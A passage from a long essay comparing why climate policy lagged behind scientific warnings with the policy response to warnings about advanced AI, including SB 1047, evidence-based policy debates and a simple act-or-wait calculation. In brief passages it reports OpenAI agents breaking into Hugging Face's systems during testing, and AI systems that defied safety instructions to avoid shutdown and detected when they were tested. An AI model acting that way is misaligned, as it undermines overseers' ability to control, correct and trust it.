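# Which explanations of climate policy delay apply to warnings about advanced AI

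## The two sets of warnings and how to compare them

Scientists began warning governments in the 1960s that burning coal, oil and gas would warm the planet, but for decades most governments passed no strong laws about it. Historians, economists and political scientists have offered several explanations for the delay. Since 2023, a different group of experts has issued repeated warnings about advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and their expected successors. Several writers have used the climate case to guess how governments will respond, or to advise them. The comparison depends on the policy lag, the time between a credible public warning and the first binding rules that address the hazard.

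### The climate warnings, 1965 to 2026

In November 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers gave him a long report on pollution with an appendix on carbon dioxide. They expected the amount of the gas in the air to rise by about a quarter by 2000, which they thought would be enough to change the climate measurably. The only remedy they discussed was scattering reflective particles over the oceans, and they did not propose burning less fuel.

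Fourteen years later, in 1979, a US National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney reviewed the early climate models and concluded that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5. Most later estimates have stayed close to that. The subject reached the front pages in June 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99 percent confident the warming was not a natural fluctuation. That year two United Nations agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the research for governments. Its first report, in 1990, stated with certainty that human emissions were adding greenhouse gases to the air. It also predicted that detecting the extra warming beyond doubt would take a decade or more, so politicians could quote whichever statement supported their position.

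In 1992 governments signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which committed them to avoid dangerous interference with the climate but set no binding cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets, but only for industrialised countries. It took force in 2005 without the United States, which had signed but never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country makes a pledge, but each chooses its own and has no legal duty to meet it.

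The length of the policy lag depends on which warning counts as credible and whose rules count as the first. Forty years passed between Johnson's report and the Kyoto Protocol taking force, but only nine between Hansen's testimony and the agreement at Kyoto. Finland began taxing carbon in 1990, while the first US federal greenhouse gas standards for cars applied to model year 2012, more than two decades after Hansen spoke. Congress did not pass its first large climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, until 2022. That law subsidised clean energy instead of capping emissions, and Congress cut back many of the subsidies in 2025.

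On 12 February 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed its 2009 endangerment finding, the official judgement that greenhouse gases threaten public health, along with the vehicle standards based on it. *Trump repeals EPA's ability to regulate climate pollution* (Nilsen, 2026) quotes a former EPA official from the George W. Bush administration who expects that, if the courts uphold the repeal, no future EPA will be able to regulate carbon dioxide without a new law from Congress. According to National Law Review's *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency's two main grounds were that the Clean Air Act gives it no power over global climate change, and that even ending all American vehicle emissions would make no material difference to the climate by 2100. The agency did not rely mainly on doubts about the science.

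The pattern is similar abroad. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, in November 2020 and on 27 January 2026, according to Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026), a Brazilian press report. Its exit from the 1992 convention is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The US government sent no delegation to COP31, the UN climate conference held in Antalya in November 2026. The talks collapsed in a dispute over phasing out fossil fuels, according to CBS News' *U.N. COP31 climate conference ends with no agreement*. Democratic politicians, whose party had won that month's congressional elections, attended anyway and promised that the country would return, according to Reuters' *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance*.

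Late and partial climate policy seems to have helped. The negotiators' last draft at Antalya put warming at just over 2.5°C if countries carry out their current plans, compared with projections of more than 4°C made before Paris. The policy lag, as defined, ends at the first binding rule, so it doesn't account for later repeals, such as those in 2026, when the US administration removed rules that had taken decades to adopt.

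### The AI warnings, 2014 to 2026

Stories about machines that turn on their makers are old, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the modern form of this worry in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a system far more capable than people might pursue goals its makers never intended, and that its makers might be unable to stop it. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings at about the same time.

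Warnings multiplied in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Critics variously called the letter insufficient, excessive, too hasty and too late, as a blogger observed shortly afterwards in Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*. No laboratory paused. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel prize for his part in developing AI, announced that he had left Google so that he could speak more freely about its dangers. At the end of that month the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale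 risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement, which Grey and Segerie (2025) reprint in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, does not mention climate change. Hundreds of experts signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The experts agree far less about how large the danger is. Grey and Segerie collected published estimates of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe, which range from 0 percent (the investor Marc Andreessen) to 99.9 percent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, puts the chance above 95 percent. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a mean of 14.4 percent for extinction within a century. Grey and Segerie add that there is no standard method for making these estimates, that many people give no time frame, and that "doom" covers several different outcomes. The estimates therefore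 record what informed people believe, whereas Charney's 3°C came from physical models that others could rerun.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title summarizes its argument. The warnings became more concrete in 2026. Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos might be able to disrupt power grids and banking systems. During testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10 percent, and Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that this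 figure was "not unreasonable".

An essay in the British magazine Prospect points out that none of this was new and considers why a junior researcher's posts had such an effect when Bostrom's book and several summits had not. It suggests that the posts may have been the last straw after growing unease about AI. The essay is hostile to the warnings. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who complains that journalists treat industry insiders as the only experts, and Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, who fears that rules written for "a future fantasy" would leave the companies' present power alone. Neither denies that AI does harm, and the essay names job losses, stolen intellectual property and disinformation among the harms that need regulation now.

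The two sets of warnings differ in who issued them and how industry responded. Academies of science and government laboratories issued the climate warnings, and the fossil fuel industry largely resisted them in public. Many of the people warning about AI build it or recently did, and some of the companies have asked for federal intervention. These people have inside knowledge, but critics have a reason to be suspicious, because saying that a product could end the world also implies that it is very powerful.

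It also makes it hard to say when to start measuring the delay. The AI policy lag already looks long if measured from 2014. But some binding AI laws already exist, so governments look quick by climate standards if the lag is measured from 2023, when leading developers signed warnings about the danger. The later date seems fairer, because few people outside a small circle would have called the warnings credible before then.

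### Five explanations of the climate delay

- The demand for proof: opponents of climate rules held that governments should wait until scientists had shown a harm, and that a prediction of one was not enough.
- Concentrated industry interests: fossil fuel companies stood to lose heavily from policies whose benefits would spread thinly over billions of people, so they fought the policies harder than most people fought for them.
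- Party alignment: American politics went through party sorting, the process by which supporters of different parties come to hold opposed views on an issue, until climate laws could pass only with one party's votes.
- National security: governments treated cheap domestic fuel as a source of national strength and were unwilling to give it up while rivals kept burning theirs.
- Missing substitutes: for most of the period nobody could offer a substitute, another way to get the same benefit without the hazard, at a price that voters would accept.

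Scholars dispute how much weight each explanation of climate delay deserves. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), trace much of the American delay to a small network of scientists and think tanks, some with industry money, who made settled findings look uncertain. The economist William Nordhaus stresses free riding, in which each country gains from the others' emissions cuts and would rather not pay for its own. In 2020 the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger replied that the evidence for free riding is thin, and that fights within each country between the likely winners and losers from climate policy explain more of the delay.

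The five explanations also overlap. A company that pays to spread doubt is exploiting the demand for proof, and a political party may adopt a position because an industry funds the party. Each explanation can still be judged separately, but one piece of evidence may support two of them.

### Writers who have compared the two cases

The lesson each writer draws from climate policy depends heavily on how that writer explains the delay. The blogger at Second Thoughts, writing in 2023, saw climate policy as a slow success. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023, and governments could mandate clean technology only once it had become affordable. The 2022 climate law then drew on the work of policy groups that had prepared for years for such an opportunity. On this account, AI safety needs patience, broad coalitions and technical fixes that legislators can require. But the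 blogger also doubted that safe AI would ever become cheaper than unsafe AI, as solar power became cheaper than coal, which removes much of the reason for optimism.

Grey and Segerie also find a model as well as a warning, but their model comes from a neighbouring case, the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. They credit the treaty to a clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternative technologies, and payments that made joining attractive to poorer countries. Their account supports two of the five explanations of delay, because governments acted when they had proof and substitutes.

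A researcher on the energy transition, writing in 2026 in Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, calls AI "climate change on steroids". One of the article's four lessons is to act early, based on economist Martin Weitzman's 2014 argument that a small chance of catastrophe can justify strong policy even when the likely damage is moderate. The others are to share the gains with the towns that host data centres, put AI revenue into a public fund, and prepare for job losses. The writer sees a large difference in timing, since the worst climate risks are decades or centuries away, whereas some AI experts expect catastrophic ones within years. This is a good argument for urgency, but the climate record shows that a good argument can achieve little on its own. The article counts carbon prices among the sound policies that Congress has never adopted.

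*Notes from the other existential risk*, also from 2026, offers a climate campaigner's five lessons, drawn mostly from the movement's own mistakes. Campaigners presented 1.5°C as a cliff edge, which the science never did. They treated adaptation to warming as surrender, dismissed China as a wrecker, relied on facts and fear to persuade people, and expected a large enough disaster to force change. The last point bears directly on the Hugging Face break-in. The campaigner cites the philosopher Roman Krznaric's idea that a crisis brings rapid change only when there is also a disruptive movement and ideas ready to use, and thinks AI has the crisis and the ideas but still lacks the movement. A weak movement is not among the five explanations of delay, but the campaigner may well be right that it matters.

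The same essay describes two differences between climate change and advanced AI. Billions of people emit carbon, while a handful of companies and perhaps a dozen or two states matter for advanced AI, which could make AI easier to govern. But people claim that AI will cure cancer, which nobody ever claimed about fossil fuels, so the case for restraint is harder to make for AI.

*Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on world politics, is more about knowledge than legislation. In its account, people changed both the climate and their technology from inside and cannot calculate the results. It cites the political scientist Bentley Allan's finding that climate scientists put warming on the political agenda without removing the large uncertainties, because they described it as a security problem that might turn catastrophic. If he is right,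 uncertainty alone does not keep a hazard off the agenda. Whether it keeps laws from passing is a separate question.

### What a comparison can show

The literature comparing AI with nuclear weapons is older and larger than the one comparing AI with climate, and researchers in it have thought harder about what such comparisons are worth. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. Critics object that the two technologies differ too much, because AI is software with uses across the whole economy, private firms lead its development, and its risks are in dispute. Hatz accepts these differences but still finds the comparison useful, because much of its value does not depend on close resemblance. Nuclear concepts such as deterrence help people say exactly how the AI case differs. The nuclear record also suggests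 which proposals will probably fail, such as an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose methods suit nuclear material far better than code. Finally, it widens the range of policies that people will discuss seriously, since statesmen in the 1940s considered handing atomic energy to an international body.

An analogy cannot prove a cause. Hatz reports two reasons from the works under review: history offers no direct counterfactual, and a single case is a sample of one. We cannot observe what would have happened since 1965 without the oil companies. Climate has one advantage over the early nuclear story, because many governments faced the same hazard at once. Britain's Parliament passed a binding climate act in 2008 with only a handful of votes against, while the US Senate never voted on Kyoto. An explanation that fits both countries deserves more trust than one that fits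 only the American case.

Comparing AI with climate also makes the AI warnings look right, because the climate warnings were right about the main thing, the warming. Nothing has yet been shown about the AI warnings. Someone could as easily compare them with those of the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrongly predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade. Delay in response to that prediction did little harm. The five explanations concern why governments wait, and they would work in much the same way whether or not the warning was true.

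Four questions apply to each explanation.

1. Did it delay climate policy?
2. Are its conditions present in AI?
3. Is its effect visible in AI policy since 2023?
4. Does something in AI weaken or reverse it?

An explanation carries over if it operated in the climate case, its conditions are present in AI, and its effect can be seen in AI policy. Passing the second test alone is weak evidence, because an industry may have strong reasons to block a law and still not have blocked one. The third test is the hardest to apply, because the record covers less than four years and few binding laws, and legislators do not always give their real reasons for a vote. A fourth question is whether the same force pushes the other way in AI, as it might if a security establishment that once defended oil supplies came to see uncontrolled AI as a threat.

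## The demand for proof before acting

People demand proof of harm before accepting any rules for two reasons. Some sincerely fear that legislators who don't yet understand a hazard will write harmful rules. Others want no rules at all and ask for proof because it takes a long time to arrive.

Climate policy gives some support to the honest fear of acting before there is proof. In 2001 Britain began taxing new cars according to how much carbon dioxide they emitted, which steered drivers towards diesel. Diesel engines emit less carbon dioxide per mile than petrol engines but more nitrogen dioxide, and on real roads they emitted far more of it than in official tests. British cities then spent years trying to keep older diesels out. If ministers had waited for road measurements, they would probably have written a better tax.

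Sincere doubt is hard to tell apart from a wish to delay, because people with either motive ask for more evidence in the same words. A record of what the speaker believed in private helps. Without one, one can ask whether the speaker will name the evidence that would be enough and support collecting it. Historians have had decades to find private records on climate, but few comparable records about AI have come to light.

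### Manufactured doubt about climate

The oil industry knew of scientists' warnings about carbon dioxide before it began to dispute the science. Three days after President Johnson's advisers published their 1965 report, the president of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, described its carbon dioxide warning to the institute's annual meeting. Exxon ran its own research on the ocean and the atmosphere from the late 1970s. In *The Causes and Costs of Climate Delay*, her written testimony to a US Senate committee, Oreskes (2023) dates the industry's shift to disputing the science to the 1980s, when scientists began to report that warming had been observed, not just forecast. In 1988, the year James Hansen testified to Congress about warming, an internal Exxon memo recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the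 greenhouse effect. The industry's calls for proof therefore increased as the evidence grew, whereas an honest demand for proof would have weakened.

In 1989 oil, coal, car and electricity firms and their trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against binding emissions cuts and told politicians and journalists that scientists poorly understood the role of greenhouse gases. In a 1995 draft, the coalition's own technical advisers wrote that the basic science of the greenhouse effect could not be denied, and they rejected the sceptics' main arguments. The coalition's operating committee dropped the passage about the sceptics. The coalition spent about $13 million on advertising against the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and closed in 2002, after BP, Shell and Ford had left.

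In April 1998, four months after the Kyoto meeting, about a dozen people from oil companies, trade associations and think tanks drafted a communications plan with the American Petroleum Institute's backing. They defined victory as average citizens recognising the uncertainties in climate science and journalists routinely reporting them. They proposed recruiting and training scientists with no public history in the climate debate, briefing reporters and science teachers, and spending several million dollars. The New York Times reported on the plan that month. It was only a proposal then, and it is hard to establish how much of it anyone carried out. Still, the drafters measured success by public doubt, and no amount of new evidence would have met that target.

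The plan does not show what the companies privately believed, but Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes investigated this for ExxonMobil in a 2023 paper in *Science*. They compared the global warming projections that company scientists had made or reported to management between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections were consistent with what happened, depending on whether the comparison allowed for differences between assumed and actual emissions. The projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade. The researchers also calculated skill scores, on which 100 percent is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming no warming. The company's projections averaged about 72 percent, while those Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

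In public, the company's executives talked quite differently. Lee Raymond, the chief executive, dismissed climate projections in 1999 as based on "completely unproven climate models" or on speculation. His successor Rex Tillerson claimed in 2015 that the models were not good enough to show what a rise from 400 to 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would do. The company's own models projected about 1.3°C of extra warming from that rise, according to Oreskes. ExxonMobil has denied suppressing climate research, but its critics had instead accused it of doing good research and then misleading the public about the results.

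Supran and his co-authors established what the company knew, but not whether its public doubt delayed any law. Oreskes concedes that nobody can ever prove why something did not happen. An essayist in the magazine Asterisk disagrees with her, arguing that the scale of fossil fuel use defeated the treaties and that denial, though real, was a lesser obstacle. Fossil fuels supplied about 90 percent of the world's primary energy in 1990 and supply about 87 percent now. Most people accept the science when pollsters ask, but they won't pay much for policies based on it. The essayist adds that uncertainty was always a good reason to cut emissions, just as it is a good reason to buy insurance, and that campaigners went wrong when they began to treat talk of uncertainty as a form of denial.

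Each account seems to explain a different part of the delay. Emissions kept rising worldwide even though most governments accepted the science, which fits the Asterisk account. But Britain, which also depended heavily on fossil fuels, passed its climate act in 2008, when many American politicians still called the science unsettled. Manufactured doubt probably helps explain why the United States fell behind comparable countries, but it explains much less about why the willing countries moved slowly.

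### California's vetoed bill and the call for evidence

California's SB 1047 was the most visible AI bill to face the demand for proof. Written by state senator Scott Wiener, it covered future models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or half a billion dollars of damage. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

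The case for waiting, as its defenders make it, has five steps:

1. Rules on AI cost something, in effort and in benefits that arrive late or never.
2. Whether a rule is worth its cost depends on facts about which systems are dangerous, in which uses, and whether the rule would make them safer.
3. For the worst harms, nobody has those facts yet.
4. The facts will arrive in time to act on them.
5. So legislators should hold back the rules until then.

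People in the California debate relied on different steps of the argument. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, relied on the lack of facts, and wrote of "little scientific evidence of harm". Newsom mostly relied on the need to know which systems are dangerous. He objected that the bill picked out models by size and cost, so it might miss smaller, specialised ones that were just as dangerous, and he wanted a law that rested on "empirical evidence and science". But he explicitly rejected waiting for a disaster. An article in the newsletter Transformer quotes him as saying that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". His position was quite different from API's in 1998, because he named a defect in one bill and said he wanted another.

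The fullest academic version of the argument came from Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, and a large group of co-authors, who posted a proposal online in 2024 and published a longer one in *Science* in July 2025. They sort harms by how good the evidence is. Scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and privacy violations are already happening. For AI-assisted hacking or biological attacks, large effects on jobs, and loss of control over AI systems, they find only partial evidence, though it may be growing. They want policy to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with a search engine. They note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used uncertainty to delay regulation, and they argue that governments should collect evidence faster instead of doing nothing. Their suggestions include testing before release, monitoring afterwards,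 public disclosure of safety practices, and legal protection for outside researchers who probe a model in good faith.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, had already replied to the online version. Their main argument distinguishes two types of rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process rules limit how developers go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They argue that thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because process rules produce evidence.

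They list 15 such measures. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks, and developers would register their most capable models with them. Developers would document:

- what each model is for and how large it is;
- the results of their own risk assessments and of independent ones;
- their plans for reducing the risks;
- how people use the model after its release;
- their security measures, their computing resources and their procedures for shutting a model down.

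The public could read these documents with sensitive parts removed, and courts could compare one developer's documents with another's. The remaining measures are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and reports on serious incidents. In February 2025, the three researchers counted nine of the fifteen measures as fully adopted by the European Union, and one each by the United States and the United Kingdom.

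Critics of the demand for proof also dispute that waiting will produce the evidence. Lawyers routinely advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because plaintiffs can use such documents in court. A company that isn't required to keep these records therefore has a reason not to. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) adds that the industry is also involved in research done elsewhere. She cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88 percent of their AI faculty had at some time worked for large technology companies or taken money from them. Casper and his co-authors complained that the 2024 proposal did not disclose its authors' industry ties. The *Science* version lists several, including a part-time job at Meta and consulting work for Nvidia.

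The three researchers are less convincing about the downsides of registering models. They call these "practically negligible", amounting to some companies occasionally doing unnecessary paperwork. They concede that light rules can lead to heavier ones and to lawsuits, but answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded people. That answer is reasonable in theory, but it would probably not reassure a company's lawyers, and the prospect of heavier rules and lawsuits gives firms a motive to fight even the mildest rules.

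The Transformer article favours a compromise called if-then commitments, in which a developer promises in advance to have specific protections in place if a model turns out to have a given dangerous capability. No restriction applies until the evidence appears, so someone who doubts the danger gives up little by agreeing. SB 1047 came close to this, because it would have made developers write and keep such commitments without dictating their content. The article also argues that people who want evidence-based rules should be willing to say which evidence would trigger them, and the writer suspects that those who won't are trying to avoid rules altogether. Choosing the trigger is difficult because there is no agreed signal of danger in AI.

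By this test Newsom's demand was mostly sincere. He convened a group of experts to say what the evidence supported, and its three leaders later helped write the *Science* article. On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and protects whistleblowers. Nearly all of it is process regulation. The demand for proof delayed California's law by a year and made it weaker, a small effect compared with the decades of delay on climate.

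### What waiting is worth

People who defend waiting depend most on the assumption that the facts will arrive in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early risks needless or wrong rules, while waiting for firm evidence risks acting too late. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, part of a series that governments commissioned at a 2023 summit in Britain. Climate scientists had already met the same problem by 1979, when the meteorologist Verner Suomi warned in the preface to a report on doubling carbon dioxide that a wait-and-see policy "may mean waiting until it is too late".

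A small calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that a precaution costs C. A harm of size L will happen with probability p unless someone prevents it, and the precaution prevents a share e of it. If the government acts now, it pays C whatever happens and expects to prevent peL of harm, so acting now is worth

peL − C.

If the government waits, it learns in time with probability q whether the danger is real. When the danger is real and the news arrives in time, it takes the precaution then and gains eL − C. When the danger is not real, it has spent nothing. When the news comes too late, it has also spent nothing, but it suffers the full harm, just as it would have done had it never acted. So waiting is worth

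qp(eL − C).

If p = 0.1, e = 0.5, L = 100 and C = 2, acting now is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 − 2 = 3. Waiting is worth q × 0.1 × (50 − 2) = 4.8q, where q is the chance of finding out in time, so waiting is better only if q exceeds 0.625. A government that thinks it has an even chance of finding out in time should therefore act now, even though it believes there is a 90 percent chance that the danger is imaginary.

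The answer changes quickly as the precaution gets dearer.

| Cost of the precaution (C) | Value of acting now | Waiting is better if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

When acting has a cost of 5, waiting is the better choice if there is any chance of learning the truth in time. So a person can sensibly reject a long pause in AI development for lack of proof and still support reporting rules. A pause has a high C because it delays whatever good AI would have done, and anyone who expects AI to cure diseases will set C very high. Filing reports costs a developer little.

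The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The harm is either real or not, and waiting never produces a false alarm.
- The precaution works as well late as early and costs the same.
- The government can't get its money back if it acts and the danger proves imaginary.
- It measures cost and harm in the same units and cares only about the average outcome, so it pays nothing extra to avoid a catastrophe.

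Several of these assumptions favour waiting. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so a late cut prevents less warming than an early one. If e, the share of the loss that action prevents, falls from 0.5 to 0.3 during the wait, even a government certain to learn the truth in time gains only 0.1 × (30 − 2) = 2.8 by waiting, compared with 3 by acting now. The formula also overstates the cost of a law that the legislature can repeal, since most of the spending stops on repeal. But early rules may be the wrong ones, as with Britain's diesel tax, and then e is smaller for acting now than for acting later.

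The calculation also leaves out the option that Casper and his co-authors recommend, which is to raise q. Suppose that q is 0.4 if the government does nothing, so that waiting is worth 1.92, and that reporting rules and independent tests would raise q to 0.8. Waiting with those rules in place is then worth 3.84, minus their cost. This is better than acting now if the rules cost less than 0.84, and better than waiting without them if they cost less than 1.92. These numbers are not estimates for AI, but they suggest that people who ask for proof should be the strongest supporters of rules that produce it.

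### How good the AI evidence is

The most serious objection to comparing warnings about climate change with warnings about AI is that they rest on different kinds of evidence. By 1965 climate scientists had an accepted physical mechanism. The physicist Gilbert Plass had shown in the 1950s that carbon dioxide absorbs heat at wavelengths that water vapour only partly absorbs, so more of the gas would warm the planet. Charles David Keeling's measurements, begun in 1958, had shown that the amount in the air was rising. From these results Plass and others could estimate how many degrees the planet would warm, and later scientists could check the estimates against measured temperatures. Nobody has a comparable theory for calculating the chance that people will lose control of an AI system. The warnings about AI rest mainly on arguments about how such systems might behave, laboratory tests, and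 surveys of expert opinion.

Estimates of the risk vary widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5 percent, and a minority of very high answers raised the average well above that. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median of 3 percent for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, gave 0.38 percent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly moved closer. With the figures used above, acting now is worthwhile only if p is greater than 0.04, or 4 percent. The median in the 2023 survey is just above that threshold, and the estimates from both tournament groups are below it. The threshold depends on L, so a person who counts extinction as far worse than 100 units will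 want to act on a much smaller chance. The experts' disagreement is therefore large enough to reverse the decision, and a survey can't resolve it.

Defenders of the AI warnings have a partial reply. Early climate warnings were also predictions, made before anyone had detected the warming, and some of the AI evidence is experimental. The most authoritative summary is the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel's 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. They report that AI systems have broken their safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down, that some can tell when they are being tested, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems don't exist. They also describe a model that found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system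 known for its security.

Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel, told reporters that it had included only findings with broad scientific agreement, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). She called the report the moment when the world "stops being able to say it didn't know". That is hard to reconcile with the panel's own list of things it does not know. It could not draw confident conclusions about how much AI adds to the risk of a deliberate pandemic, about jobs, or about whether existing AI rules work, and its mandate excludes military uses. Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, described the central danger in the UN (2026) press release as the inability of science to guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is true and worrying, but the lack of a safety guarantee is not evidence of danger.

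Part of the gap comes from who holds the evidence. Government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share, and the developers design most of the tests, as the UN panel points out. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in public comments to US agencies, discusses a related danger called information capture, in which regulated companies gain control of a decision through the volume and complexity of what they submit. Outsiders who ask for proof have to ask people who would lose by supplying it. Exxon also had climate projections in its own files, but university scientists could measure the air and build models without its help. Few people outside the AI companies can examine the most capable models in any depth.

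Warnings about AI gain some credibility when company heads repeat them, though Hiscott offers the cynical reading that by playing up a danger, a firm can present itself as the only one able to manage it.

As of 2026, demanding proof is a more reasonable response to warnings of AI catastrophe than it was to climate warnings after 1988, when warming was already evident in the temperature records. The climate warnings of the 1950s, before Keeling's carbon dioxide measurements, are a closer comparison, although the physics behind them was firmer than the basis for warnings of AI catastrophe. The demand is much less reasonable for harms that are already happening, such as fraud and AI-assisted hacking, because the proof exists.

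### Evidence without power

Some writers think the argument about proof misses the point. Savage Minds' *The Lesson for AI From Climate*, an opinion piece about the UN panel, is the bluntest. Emissions are now more than 50% higher than when the IPCC first reported, and the piece concludes that evidence changes nothing unless somebody with power wants to use it. It predicts the same future for the AI panel. It argues that businesses could act but don't want to, campaigners want to but can't, and governments could in principle be both willing and able, but none will risk falling behind in a race. Its remedy is for people who care about the problem to stop writing reports and win elections.

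The claim about emissions is right, but the conclusion goes too far. Projected warming has fallen considerably since before the Paris Agreement, and governments would hardly have subsidised solar panels so heavily without the scientists' reports. Still, the piece exposes a weakness in explaining delay by the demand for proof. If missing proof had been the main obstacle, the United States should have passed strong laws once the proof arrived, and for the most part it did not. Even the 2026 repeal of the endangerment finding did not rest mainly on doubts about the science. At least some of those who asked for proof had other reasons for opposing the rules, which remained after the proof arrived.

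In the United States, evidence had the most effect where a law already required the government to act on it. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate a pollutant from cars once it judges that the pollutant endangers public health. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases count as pollutants under the act, and that the agency could not refuse to make that judgement for general policy reasons. The agency made its finding in 2009, and the first greenhouse gas standards for cars followed within months, with no new vote in Congress. If-then commitments would work the same way for AI if legislators wrote them into law. The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision, which imposes extra duties on developers once the European Commission classes a model as a systemic risk. American federal law has no equivalent for AI, so even an undisputed finding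 of danger would not require any agency to act.

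## The lack of a measurement like temperature

A law that takes effect once a danger appears needs an agreed way to detect that danger. Climate negotiators had global mean temperature. Several groups publish numbers that journalists and investors treat as the equivalent for AI, but each number has serious faults, some of which would remain even if the tests improved.

### What climate scientists could measure

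Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, when the air there held about 315 parts per million. It now holds more than 425, and stations elsewhere record nearly the same rise. Thermometer readings good enough for a global average go back to the 1850s. Scientists therefore have long records of both the cause of warming and the warming itself, each expressed as a single number.

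Physics connects the two. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming, so the eventual warming is

S × log₂(C / C₀),

where C₀ is the old concentration, C is the new one and S is the warming per doubling. If S is 3°C, as the Charney panel estimated in 1979, a rise from the pre-industrial 280 parts per million to 425 gives 3 × 0.6 = 1.8°C. The world has warmed by about 1.4°C so far. The two figures shouldn't match exactly, because the oceans heat slowly and other pollutants push the temperature both up and down, but they are close enough to be a real check on the theory.

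Warming also rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted. In its 2021 report, the IPCC estimated about 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes. A government can therefore turn a temperature target into an emissions budget. For an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, the world could emit about 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020, or roughly 12 years of emissions at the rate of the time. Britain's climate act similarly sets a legal cap on emissions for each five-year period.

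### The AI candidates

Benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions or tasks, are the most common measure of AI. A benchmark score is precise, but it covers only its own subject. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018 language models could beat people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most work. Scores can also jump without warning. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, to "resist AIs for several years at least". *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model soon solved over 25 percent of them, up from 2 percent for earlier models.

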